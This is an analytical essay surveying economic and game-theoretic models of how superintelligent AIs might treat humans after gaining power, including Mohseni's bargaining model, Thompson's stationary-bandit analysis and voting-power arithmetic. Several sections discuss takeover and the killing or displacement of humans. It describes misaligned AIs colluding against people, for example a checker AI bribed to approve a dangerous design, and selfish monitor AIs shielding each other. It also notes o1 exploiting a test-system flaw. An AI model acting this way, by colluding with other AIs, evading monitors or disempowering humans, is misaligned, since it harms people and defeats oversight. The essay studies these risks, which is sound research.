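If generous AIs leave humans 5 percent and monitors confiscate half of what a selfish AI has, monitors need to catch at least 10 percent of selfish AIs. It can also count as punishment if a developer retires an AI or customers stop using it. So the requirement isn't very demanding as long as someone can still tell which AIs are selfish.

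Monitoring can fail when AIs monitor each other, because selfish AIs may not report other selfish AIs. Suppose monitors catch 20 percent of selfish AIs when these are rare, and the rate falls as selfish AIs replace honest monitors. Selfish AIs then die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor, though humans may be poor monitors of much more capable AIs.

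A few very generous AIs wouldn't be enough either. If several AIs care about human welfare to different degrees, each would prefer that another provide for humans. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The most generous AIs grow more slowly than those that keep everything, and humans eventually have at most what they need to match their old welfare.

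This weakens the argument that humanity would be safer if a tenth of a large population of AIs were aligned. That tenth might be generous at first, but its share of the world's resources would shrink. But this result depends on each AI growing in proportion to what it keeps. If AIs mainly gained resources by pleasing human customers or regulators, generosity might help them grow.

### Are an AI's goals insatiable?

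Mohseni assumes, without proving, that AI becomes more independent and harder to damage as it becomes more capable. The previous section gave economic reasons to expect growing independence, though new tasks that only humans can do might keep appearing. In other models, by contrast, the stronger party does best by limiting what it takes. If an independent AI could get everything it wanted without affecting what humans have, humans would lose nothing when bargaining failed.

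The choice of bargaining rule matters less. Mohseni tried two standard alternatives to Nash's rule. When independence was above 80 percent, the median required alignment was about 0.96 or 0.97 under all three rules.

The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect depends most on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals. The premise is that, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans at the share that restores their baseline.

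An AI that leaves humans 5 percent always gives up 5 percent of its potential output, which is half a paperclip at a capability of 10 and 50 paperclips at 1,000. If it values every paperclip equally, it has to care far more about humans to give up 50 than to give up half of one. But an AI that wants to achieve as large a fraction of its potential as possible gives up the same fraction in both cases, so it needs no more alignment at 1,000 than at 10.

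In Mohseni's own calculations, 42 percent of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's output grew with capability, and none did when it didn't grow. Among cases where the AI was highly independent, had great bargaining power and could do humans great harm, the median required alignment was 0.98 with growing value and 0.51 without it. Even without growth, humans needed the AI to care about them in nearly all of these cases, though not almost perfectly.

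The usual argument for the premise is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. This makes it likely that a superintelligence would want more, but it doesn't establish how the value of an extra unit changes with capability. The AI would also have to keep finding uses for resources faster than technology reduced what humans need. If the productivity of resources in human hands grows as fast as the AI's capability, the required alignment stays the same. A capability of 1,000 and a productivity of 2,000 give the same bound, 0.44, as 10 and 20. Mohseni doubts that this can continue, because there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need.

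The model also gives the level of alignment an AI with limited goals needs to accept correction, which might stop it from achieving what it currently wants. Suppose humans value control and consumption equally, and the AI has almost fully achieved its goal. The required alignment is then about 0.17 if full control gives humans a 10 percent chance of correcting the AI, and about 0.64 if the chance is 90 percent. The AI must therefore be more aligned to accept more effective oversight, but the required alignment doesn't increase with its capability.

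### Do humans become cheap to keep?

Barnett, whose wage forecasts appeared in the previous section, is more hopeful. He argues that AIs that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them, because people would no longer be much of an obstacle. Others add that a vastly larger economy could support humans with a tiny fraction of its output. Mohseni agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who wanted only to consume.

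In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes a stronger version of this argument, made by some enthusiasts for fast AI development, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone even without alignment because the Solar System has so much else to offer. He imagines a superintelligence that builds a shell around the Sun to capture its energy. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send you $77, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence's abundant energy is likewise no reason to expect it to leave Earth its sunlight.

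He also argues that the energy needed to keep humans alive was never the obstacle. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large Solar System to do it. If it didn't want to, it could get a little more of everything else by capturing the sunlight that would otherwise reach Earth.

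The model shows why the size of the Solar System might not help humans. Suppose an AI expands from using only Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's. The fraction it needs to leave for Earth becomes about two billion times smaller, but its total output becomes about two billion times larger, so it gives up the same number of paperclips to spare Earth. An AI that values every paperclip equally therefore needs to care about humans just as much as before, while one that cares about the share of its output it gives up now loses almost nothing by sparing Earth.

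Readers of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected to the choice of Arnault, who has given roughly $100 million to charity. One argued that humanity would be asking to keep something it already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. Another replied, in the voice of a future AI, that many other beings could make similar claims and that humans had set aside little land for the species they displaced. Arnault's donations show that a very rich agent may spend a little on others, but he has human sympathies. Yudkowsky used Arnault more narrowly, as an example of someone who won't give up even a tiny part of his wealth for a goal he doesn't share.

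#### Whether a little care would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky about AIs that don't care about people at all. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he writes that if such AIs held all the power and nobody else gave them a reason to spare people, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks AIs might care slightly, and that this could be enough for them to keep people alive. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and lose them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

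Greenblatt guesses there is an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because other powerful beings would reward them for it. He puts the chance at about 70 percent that such a motive exists and is enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people. These are informal guesses about a situation nobody has observed. He still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, partly because killing people might help the AIs gain or keep power.

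Survival in this sense is also far worse than Mohseni's pre-AI baseline. An AI with only a very small motive to keep people alive might destroy the oceans and forests and keep people in shelters. Leaving Earth habitable would take more resources, though Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of those available in the long run.

The land and energy that people use may be a tiny share of what is available to AIs in the long run, but they are a significant share while the AIs are still mostly on Earth. A patient AI could accept leaving them to people and wait for the much larger resources beyond Earth. An impatient AI might not, and neither might AIs in an industrial race who feared that a month's delay would let a rival win. Redwood Research lists both as cases in which AIs caring a little about humans would not be enough to protect them. A world of many competing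 superintelligences seems especially prone to such races.

Competition would threaten the AIs' generosity most early on, when supporting humans takes a larger share of their resources, and much less once they had spread far beyond Earth. Suppose each generation of AIs makes copies in proportion to the resources it keeps, and nobody punishes selfishness. If generosity takes 5 percent of an AI's resources, selfish variants grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 90 generations. If it takes 4.5 parts in ten billion, the same growth would need about ten billion generations.

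People who argue that supporting humans would take only a small share of the Solar System's resources still have to show that the AIs that come to power would care about humans at all, and in a way people would welcome. They also have to show that this care would last through the early period.

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if no AI powerful enough to protect Earth cares even slightly about keeping people alive. The sunlight arithmetic assumes this, so it can't establish it. He argues separately that at least some AIs would want everything, because companies would replace an AI that was content with a solar panel in the woods, and because training on harder problems makes AIs more persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself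 and had it print the answer. That is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would care about people.

Like Yudkowsky's example of land in the Americas, the arithmetic leaves out what it would take to overcome resistance. Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, doubts that humans would let industrial growth kill them without fighting back, and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If resistance were too weak to make taking Earth unprofitable, it could backfire by giving even an AI that cared slightly about humans a reason to remove them first.

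## Models in which a stronger party limits what it takes

In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to leave them anything once it neither needs nor fears them. The economist Henry Thompson (not the Thompson who commented on Restrepo's chapter) is more hopeful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Thompson argues that a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get would often do best by taking only part of what people have.

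Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson goes through four situations, each with less protection for humans than the last, and asks when the AI would hold back in each.

Thompson ranks the outcomes for each side, placing stealing above trading for the AI, for example, but doesn't estimate how much better one outcome is than another. The model can therefore be used to work out what restraint would require, but not how likely it is. Tyler Cowen, who publicised the paper on Marginal Revolution in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), presented it as a contribution to a literature, not the final word.

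### When people can punish theft

In the first situation, human governments are still strong enough to punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys or steals the zinc. If it steals, humans can ignore the theft or spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI, perhaps by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft, so it trades if it expects punishment.

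The AI will expect humans to punish a theft only if punishing is worth it to them once the theft has happened. If a theft takes 10 units from the humans and punishing it would use up 6, they will punish, so the AI will trade instead. The AI will steal if punishing would use up 15, because the humans will let the theft go. Thompson compares this to the way societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

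If humans tolerate thefts too small to be worth punishing, a clever thief could steal often and keep each theft that small. Humans might then punish even small thefts to discourage later ones, but Thompson's first situation has only one encounter, so no later thefts can occur. In any case, a superintelligence could probably evade or undo any punishment, and Thompson assumes it can in the other three situations.

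### Fleeing to a rival

In the second situation, several equally strong AIs each control their own area. Humans can leave one AI for a rival that treats them better, which is called an exit option, but they can move only part of their zinc production. The local AI can now also "skim", taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay.

The AI and the humans meet again and again. If the AI steals everything, it gets a large amount, *S*, once. People then leave, and it gets only a small amount, *s*, in each later period. If it skims, it gets a middling amount, *T*, every period. The choice depends on the AI's discount factor, *δ*, which is what a unit received next period is worth to it today. A patient AI has a discount factor close to 1. The AI skims if

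*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right side is the extra amount the stronger party would get today by stealing everything. The left side is what it would lose by driving people away.

Tiebout (1956) made a similar argument about towns in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. If people can move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best, their moves show what they want, much as purchases do in a market. Tiebout assumed that there are many towns, that people know what each one offers and can move freely, and that they live on dividends and so don't need to stay near a job.

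People living among superintelligences would have trouble meeting these conditions. They might not be able to tell how a much cleverer AI intended to treat them. They also couldn't take land or mines with them, so someone who lived on the income from a farm would lose that income by leaving.

Humans would also need somewhere to go. In Tiebout's theory, only towns below their best size try to attract residents, because newcomers lower the average cost of services. Full towns use zoning and similar rules to keep people out. Likewise, a rival AI would have a selfish reason to take people in only if they brought more than they used up. Thompson assumes that the rival would steal less than the local AI, and suggests that it might want less zinc, be kinder or be better at stealing. Kindness is a form of alignment, though, and the model is meant to work without alignment.

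### A ruler with a lasting stake

In the third situation, people can't leave, either because one AI dominates all the others or because the AIs have agreed not to compete. Humans have no moves in the game, but the AI can still choose between stealing everything and "taxing", which means taking a regular amount and leaving people enough that they keep producing.

The condition for restraint is the same as before, but the later payoff from stealing is now small because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. Suppose stealing everything yields 100 units once and 10 in each later period, while taxing yields 40 every period. By stealing, the AI gains an extra 60 today but loses 30 in every later period. It taxes if *δ*(100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40, so its discount factor must be at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds, both choices are worth 120 units today. At 0.9, taxing is worth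 400 and stealing only 190.

Thompson takes this argument from Olson (1993), who developed it in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* to explain how governments arise. Olson's example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed the people in his territory heavily but also suppressed bandits. Most of them apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he never stopped taking from them. Olson argued that a "roving bandit" takes everything and moves on, whereas a "stationary bandit" with a monopoly on theft gets more over time by leaving people a reason to work.

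A stationary bandit even has a reason to spend money on its victims. If it takes a third of what they produce, it gains by spending a dollar on roads or policing whenever this raises their output by more than three dollars. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters the cattle. Thompson similarly expects that a patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive.

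The comparison with cattle also shows how little protection this restraint gives people. Olson's ruler raises taxes until any further increase would reduce the total collected, so people keep only as much as maximizes the ruler's revenue. They survive and may even prosper a little, but they have no say in the tax rate. This is hard to call bargaining power, because people affect the ruler's choice only through how much they produce when taxed.

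#### Would the AI be patient?

Olson's argument assumes that the ruler expects to stay. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and so behaves like a roving bandit. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient because they have no natural lifespan and can keep backups. Some safety researchers have suggested making AIs care only about the short term so they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. In Thompson's model, this could backfire if such an AI became powerful anyway, because it would take everything at once.

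But an AI that could live forever might still expect to lose its territory. Suppose it has a discount factor of 0.95 and a 30 percent chance each period that a rival will take over. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, just below two thirds, so it steals everything while it can. Rivalry between AIs gives people somewhere to flee in the second situation, but it could also shorten the time horizon that protects them in the third.

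Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax rate, because people who trust it will produce more. Olson doubts such promises because an autocrat, by definition, faces no independent court or rival power that could enforce them. He also found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers in history who had always respected their subjects' property.

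In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are much better than roving ones. He points out that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. An AI might pursue its goal more consistently than either of them did, which would make Olson's theory a better guide to its behaviour. Even then, the AI would have reason to protect people only while keeping them was its most profitable choice.

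### Payment in advance

In the last situation, the AI meets people only once and has no interest in their future. If they have produced a lot of zinc, it takes everything. Thompson proposes that people produce only what they need to survive unless the AI pays them in advance, because it can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced.

Humans now move first. If they produce only for subsistence, the AI can steal what little they have, ignore them and do something else, or pay now for zinc it will receive later. Suppose stealing is worth 5 units to the AI, doing something else is worth 40, and paying for zinc is worth 50, but it has to wait for the 50. It pays in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 40/50, or 0.8. If doing something else were worth 60 units, the AI wouldn't pay however patient it was.

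In the model, if the AI pays in advance, humans get as much as they would from free trade, which is more than they get when an AI taxes them. These payoffs don't match Thompson's description of human welfare as getting worse from each situation to the next.

This good result depends partly on what the model leaves out. The AI in the model can't force people to work, though an AI that can take everything they own might be able to. People in the model also always keep their promise, because breaking it saves them no effort and lets the AI seize the little they have. In reality, they could take the payment and skip the work, and they would have less to lose by doing so if they owned less. An AI that foresaw this might not offer the payment.

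#### Traders and villages in west central Africa

There is historical evidence that payment in advance can work. Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the source of Thompson's last model, uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Trading caravans, often of 70 or 80 people, went inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast, while the villages were mostly unfortified and couldn't move. No government had authority over both sides.

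Many villages left the ivory, rubber and wax uncollected until a trader had paid. The traveller Paul Pogge reported this reluctance, and said that traders then waited months or years for delivery. The traders usually paid in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, which the villagers soon used up, so there was little to take back. A trader who was owed ivory also had a reason to keep the village safe from other traders. By the end of the century, legal exports from the remote interior through Angola were worth nearly $4 million a year.

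Ivory and rubber take a long time to gather, so traders might have had to pay in advance even without any threat of theft. Leeson's better evidence is that the reports rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when traders mainly wanted slaves, but often mention it in the second half, after Portugal had banned the slave trade in Angola and traders turned to ivory, rubber and wax. That fits Leeson's theory, although the change in goods alone could also explain it.

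Credit didn't protect every kind of wealth. A village could leave ivory in the forest, but it couldn't hide its people or cattle when a caravan arrived. Leeson argues that villages whose wealth was mainly in slaves and livestock remained worth robbing, and that they made up for it by charging traders a tribute for permission to trade. The tribute didn't stop impatient traders from attacking, but it worked as insurance because the payments from patient traders helped cover the losses.

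### Clearing people away

Thompson concludes that an AI would take everything only if it was impatient and people could neither punish it nor leave. But in the model, the AI can't clear people away and use their land and energy itself. Land and sunlight are more like cattle than ivory that still has to be collected, because they can be taken whether or not anyone agrees to work.

Suppose the AI in the earlier example can also clear people away at a one-time cost of 100 units, net of anything it seizes from them, and then make 50 units a period with its own machines. Taxing still yields 40 a period, and stealing still yields 100 once and 10 a period afterwards.

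| Discount factor | Value today of stealing | Value today of taxing | Value today of replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | 4,900 |

An impatient AI steals from people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them. Replacing people costs the AI 100 units at the start and then yields 10 units per period. With a discount factor of *δ*, those gains are worth 10/(1 − *δ*) units today, which exceeds the cost when *δ* is above 0.9.

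If the AI could make only 41 units a period by itself, replacing people would still be worthwhile if it were patient enough, but its discount factor would have to be above 0.99. If it could make 40 or less, replacing them would not be worthwhile however patient it was. So patience protects people only while they yield more to the AI than their land and energy would yield without them. If they yield less, Thompson's argument that superintelligences will be patient becomes a reason to worry.

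An AI could also tax people at first and replace them later. Suppose the tax stays at 40 units a period, while the AI's own machines could at first produce 20 units a period from the same land. If the machines' output grew by 5 percent a period, it would exceed the tax after 15 periods. Many periods of restraint would therefore be poor evidence that the restraint would last. Taxes might grow too, since an AI that lived off them would invest in making people more productive, but taxing people would remain more profitable in the long run only if their output grew as fast as the machines' output.

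People who could resist effectively would be harder to clear away. If removing them took 1,000 units instead of 100, the AI in the table would need a discount factor above 0.99 to prefer replacement. That would protect people, but the protection would come from their ability to do damage, which Thompson assumes they have lost after the first situation.

#### Is human output worth keeping?

Thompson thinks human output will stay valuable because of comparative advantage. As in Smith's argument about human doctors, the AI may get more value from using its processing power for other work, such as designing nanomachines, so it would leave the zinc to people. This argument depends on processing power staying scarce, and it doesn't account for the land and energy people use while they work.

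Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight uses the example of selling Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence might value zinc mined by humans highly and still have no reason to keep the miners if machines could produce the same zinc from fewer resources.

In Olson's account of early societies, hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer other tribes or hold slaves, because captives produced too little beyond what they ate to be worth guarding. Stationary bandits appeared once farming produced a surplus they could tax. Even if people remained as productive as they are now, a superintelligence could again have little reason to keep them as subjects if its machines made better use of the land.

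Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people, and expects it to have little reason to steal. It might still harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution, and Thompson suggests that they could pay it to stop. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But people can be willing to pay without having anything the AI wants. An AI that needs no human labour can still want more land and energy, and it has little reason to accept these as payment if it could simply take them.

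Thompson's standard of success is that people avoid losing everything, while Mohseni's is that they end up at least as well off as before AI. A heavily taxed population could therefore meet the first standard but not the second. Their main disagreement about what the AI would do is over whether human output stays worth having. Suppose people produce 50 units a period and the AI takes 40. If the AI could remove them at no loss to itself, it would do better without them once it could make more than 40 units from the same resources, which Mohseni would describe as an independence of more than 80 percent. Thompson assumes the AI stays below such a threshold, while Mohseni assumes it eventually passes it.

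## Whether rivalry among strong AIs gives a weak party influence

If the AIs are divided, even people who produce nothing an AI wants may have something to offer, because their support could decide which side wins. Small parties sometimes have this kind of power in parliaments. *Voting power*, an online introduction to the mathematics of the subject, gives an example in which three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and 51 are needed to win. Any two states can win together and none can win alone, so the state with 2 votes is as powerful as each of the others.

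### The chance of being decisive

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this power in their 1954 paper *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In their model, members join a coalition one at a time, and every order is equally likely. At some point a new member's votes turn the losing coalition into a winning one. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is its probability of being that new member.

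Suppose 20 equally strong AIs have 5 votes each and humanity has 1, so a majority is 51 of 101 votes. Ten AIs have only 50 votes, but they win if humanity joins them, while eleven AIs win without it. If the 21 members join a coalition in random order, humanity is decisive only when it joins eleventh, which has a chance of 1/21. The AIs share the remaining 20/21 equally, so each also has a 1/21 chance of being decisive. By this measure, humanity has as much power as any AI with less than 1 percent of the votes.

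If one more AI with 5 votes joins, the total is 106 votes and a majority is 54. Ten AIs and humanity now have 51 votes and lose, while eleven AIs have 55 and win without humanity. Humanity's vote can never change the result, so its index is 0.

Humanity lost its influence here because an odd number of equal AIs can't tie, even though it is no weaker relative to any single AI than before. With 20 AIs, humanity would have an index of 1/21 even if it had only a thousandth of a vote, because that would still break a tie.

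Exact ties are unlikely among AIs of different strengths. If the votes of the 20 AIs varied irregularly around 5, humanity's index would be close to its share of the votes, about 1 percent. That index would fall roughly a thousandfold if the AIs became a thousand times as strong and humanity didn't. Rivalry among many unequal AIs therefore gives a weak party much less influence than the example with equal AIs suggests.

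### When votes can be taken or ignored

The index assumes that nobody can seize a vote. Suppose one of the 20 AIs takes humanity's vote, giving it 6 votes. It is then decisive whenever nine or ten of the other 19 AIs have joined before it. Its index rises from 1/21 to 1/10, while each of the other AIs loses only about half a percent of its own. Being decisive can therefore make a weak party a more attractive target. The AI might not need force if it could persuade people to vote as it wished.

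The index also assumes that everyone obeys the result of a vote. A small party's votes count in a parliament because courts, police and habit make the losers accept the outcome. If the AIs have no authority above them, a "vote" has to represent something that would matter in a fight, such as factories, chips or weapons. Humanity's weight might then be far smaller than one fifth of an AI's.

The index also doesn't account for permanent blocs. If eleven of the 20 AIs always vote together, they have 55 votes, and no one else, including the other nine AIs, has any power. Even without such a bloc, the index would overstate humanity's influence if the AIs preferred each other as partners.

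An experiment shows that such preferences can matter. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could settle the split, so each had a third of the power. The researchers labelled some players as AIs, although all were people and none could see their own label.

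In groups with both labels, the supposed AIs earned about 18 percent less than the other players. They took part in 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for the others, but most of the earnings gap came from getting smaller shares when they did take part. They earned less even when all three players agreed. This shows that equal votes don't guarantee equal shares, but it is evidence about how people treat supposed AIs, and AIs might treat people quite differently.

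### Would the strong stay divided?

A weak party can benefit from a balance of power only while it lasts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model whether the first superintelligence could eliminate the next one. It succeeds if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag in development plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, a rival that is 15 days behind survives, but one that is 60 days behind doesn't. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think an attack will probably take less time than the lag and defence combined, which would leave only one AI.

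In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) is more optimistic about rivals catching up. Wu argues that turning a discovery into dominance takes time, and that rivals can usually develop a countermeasure sooner. For example, scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States didn't test a bomb until 1945 and never gained control of the world with it. The example is only moderately reassuring, because superintelligences might turn discoveries into weapons much faster than people did.

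Even if many AIs survive, they may not stay rivals. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

In one of his examples, people use one AI to check another. They ask an AI that secretly wants staples to design tiny machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips to look for dangers in the design. They hope the difference in goals will keep the checker honest. But the designer could promise half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify the promise, it gains more by approving the design than by warning people.

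*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar argument that depends less on unusual abilities. It gives the example of a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other by offering each its knowledge of the land. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often. Between meetings with the tribe, they use its offer as a bargaining chip in their own talks and eventually find a deal that suits them both better. AIs could do the same to humans if they negotiate thousands of times faster than we do.

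Speed makes a deal between two AIs easier to reach, but that deal isn't necessarily the best one for either of them. An AI that gained enough from human help would keep the humans informed and wait for their reply. Rival empires also talked to each other more easily than to weaker peoples, yet they sometimes courted those peoples, as around the Great Lakes. At other times they divided a weaker state between them, as in Poland.

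The same essay suggests that superintelligences might cooperate without communicating. Good reasoners tend to use similar methods, so each AI could predict the others by examining its own thinking, and would know that if it chose to cooperate, they would too. But an AI that correctly predicts an attack has a reason to attack first. The essay responds that an AI planning to betray the others would expect them to plan the same, and that all of them would do better by dropping the plan. This works only if their decisions are very closely linked, which is doubtful for AIs with different training and goals.

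### Promises that rivals can check

AIs that can read each other's code might be able to make promises without a court to enforce them. Suppose two AIs can each keep the peace or attack. Each gets 50 units if both keep the peace and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. Each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 20 each.

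Now suppose each AI hands the decision to a program that reads the other's program before acting. One AI submits a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical and attacks if it isn't. If the other AI submits the same program, they both get 50. If it submits anything else, it faces an attack and gets at most 20. Neither AI can gain by changing its program, so the peace holds even though they don't trust each other.

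A rule that requires identical programs is fragile because one harmless difference would start a war. More capable AIs might instead prove facts about how a different program will behave. *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that the AIs could build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own, then give it all their resources. Each AI would check the successor's goals before handing anything over.

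The essay gives several reasons why people couldn't join such an agreement. They couldn't tell what a superintelligence's code would do, and they don't know how to write down their own values precisely enough to put them into the successor. An AI could help them with both problems, but an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to add another party to the division. It could also pretend to help, and they wouldn't notice.

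The argument assumes that superintelligences can understand each other's minds. Current AIs consist largely of enormous arrays of numbers, and Yudkowsky himself stresses how little people know about what goes on inside them. Superintelligences might do much better, but each would also have to confirm that the code it saw was the code running, and that no hidden copy would act differently. Showing a rival its code would also be dangerous, because the rival could search it for weaknesses. While companies still control their AIs, they may refuse to let competitors inspect them.

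Humans might also be able to take part without understanding everything. Checking a mathematical proof is often far easier than finding it, and a simple computer program can do the checking. An AI could in principle prove that it will supply a certain amount of energy every year, which is much easier to state than the whole of human values. People could make their own promises by giving a program control of a payment, so the AI wouldn't have to predict their behavior. They would still need some way to know that the AI's machines were running the program described in the proof. More fundamentally, an AI has no reason to offer people such a promise unless it wants something from them.

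### How a settlement among AIs could fail

Conflicting goals alone wouldn't keep the AIs from making deals with each other. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that economic models don't generally predict war between parties just because they want different things. War wastes resources, so rational parties usually prefer a deal if they have enough information and can negotiate one. The commenter uses this to argue that AIs would compromise with humans, but it is at least as good an argument that they would compromise with each other.

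Deals break down when parties can't tell how strong the others are, or can't trust them to keep their word. Both problems could arise between AIs, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and an AI that is growing faster than its rivals may not keep today's terms. However, Mohseni cites Goldstein's argument that these problems are unusually likely between humans and AI. If so, AIs may still find it easier to agree with each other than with people, even if they have trouble doing so.

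A deal that leaves humans out can also fail if humans offer one of the AIs a better one. Suppose two AIs and humanity are dividing 100 units, and any two of them can impose a split on the third. The AIs agree to take 50 each. Humanity can offer the first AI 70 and keep 30. The second AI might respond by offering the first one 80 and keeping 20, and humanity could then offer the second AI 50. Under any split, some pair could do better by making a different deal, so neither AI can shut humanity out just by making offers.

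But if the first AI accepts the 70 units and wins with humanity's help, it might also keep the 30 it promised people unless someone can make it hand them over. Humans may side with it anyway, because a one in ten chance of getting 30 units is better than getting nothing. The AI can get their support with a promise it will probably break, so people could decide which AI wins and still gain very little. If the two AIs can make a binding agreement to split evenly before humanity makes its offer, people don't have even that influence.

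#### Luxembourg and its neighbours

Weak states have sometimes gained a great deal from joining a coalition. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) examines the case of Luxembourg in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy each had 4 votes in the Community's Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands each had 2, and Luxembourg had 1. When the Council used weighted voting, a proposal from the European Commission generally needed 12 of these 17 votes. The other states all had even numbers of votes, so no group of them could have exactly 11. Luxembourg's vote could therefore never decide whether such a proposal passed, and its index of voting power was 0.

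But Luxembourg had close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had settled their position by majority among themselves and then voted together, Luxembourg's index would have been 0.10. Its entire gain would have come from its two partners, whose indices would each have fallen from 0.15 to 0.10, while those of the large states would not have changed.

They had reasons to be generous, including decades of economic cooperation and many common interests. A group of AIs that gave humanity an equal say would likewise give up some of its own influence, and would need a reason to do so.

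Luxembourg also had influence as a mediator. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the French and the other governments in contact. In 1966 he proposed a compromise that gave each state an informal veto when its vital interests were at stake. A weak party can be good at mediating partly because nobody fears it. But Werner could follow the dispute as well as the other negotiators, and people might not be able to follow one among superintelligences. AIs that could verify each other's promises would also need a mediator less.

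### How many caring AIs would be enough

Humans don't need to take part in negotiations among AIs if some of those AIs care about them. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* expects AIs that partly share human values to form a natural coalition around their concern for humanity, while AIs with unrelated goals would have less to unite them. The commenter compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis powers in the Second World War.

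The comparison supports the idea that shared values help a coalition hold together, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. The Allies included the Soviet Union, which joined them because of a common enemy. Indifferent AIs that all wanted the resources people use could similarly unite against the caring ones.

The voting example shows how much depends on whether they do. Suppose again that 20 AIs have 5 votes each and humanity has 1, but some of the AIs always vote with humanity.

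| AIs that always side with humanity | Power of humanity and these AIs if the others act separately | Power if the others always vote together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | none |
| 2 | 16 percent | none |
| 5 | 38 percent | none |
| 9 | 83 percent | none |
| 10 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, one AI in ten is aligned. Humanity's side then has about 16 percent of the power if the other AIs are divided, but none if they unite. For humanity's side to have power against a united opposition, half of the AIs would have to be aligned. Fewer would be needed if defending people is easier than attacking them, because a minority too small to win a vote could still make an attack not worthwhile.

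#### What caring AIs would have to give up

Suppose each of the 20 AIs has 5 units of resources, and the AIs would gain another 5 units in total by taking human land and energy. Two of the AIs care about people. They can deter the rest if they are able and willing to make attackers lose more than 5 units. If each unit the two use for defence makes the attackers lose one unit, they must be ready to use more than half of the 10 units they own between them. If each unit makes the attackers lose five, the two must be ready to use only slightly more than one.

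Greenblatt's argument that a little care might be enough was mainly about AIs leaving people alone. Defending people against others can require far more care, so an AI might care enough to leave people alone but not enough to defend them. If all 20 AIs planned to divide the 5 units equally, an AI that refused its share would give up a quarter of a unit. In the harder case, each of the two defenders has to risk more than 2.5 units, which is more than ten times as much.

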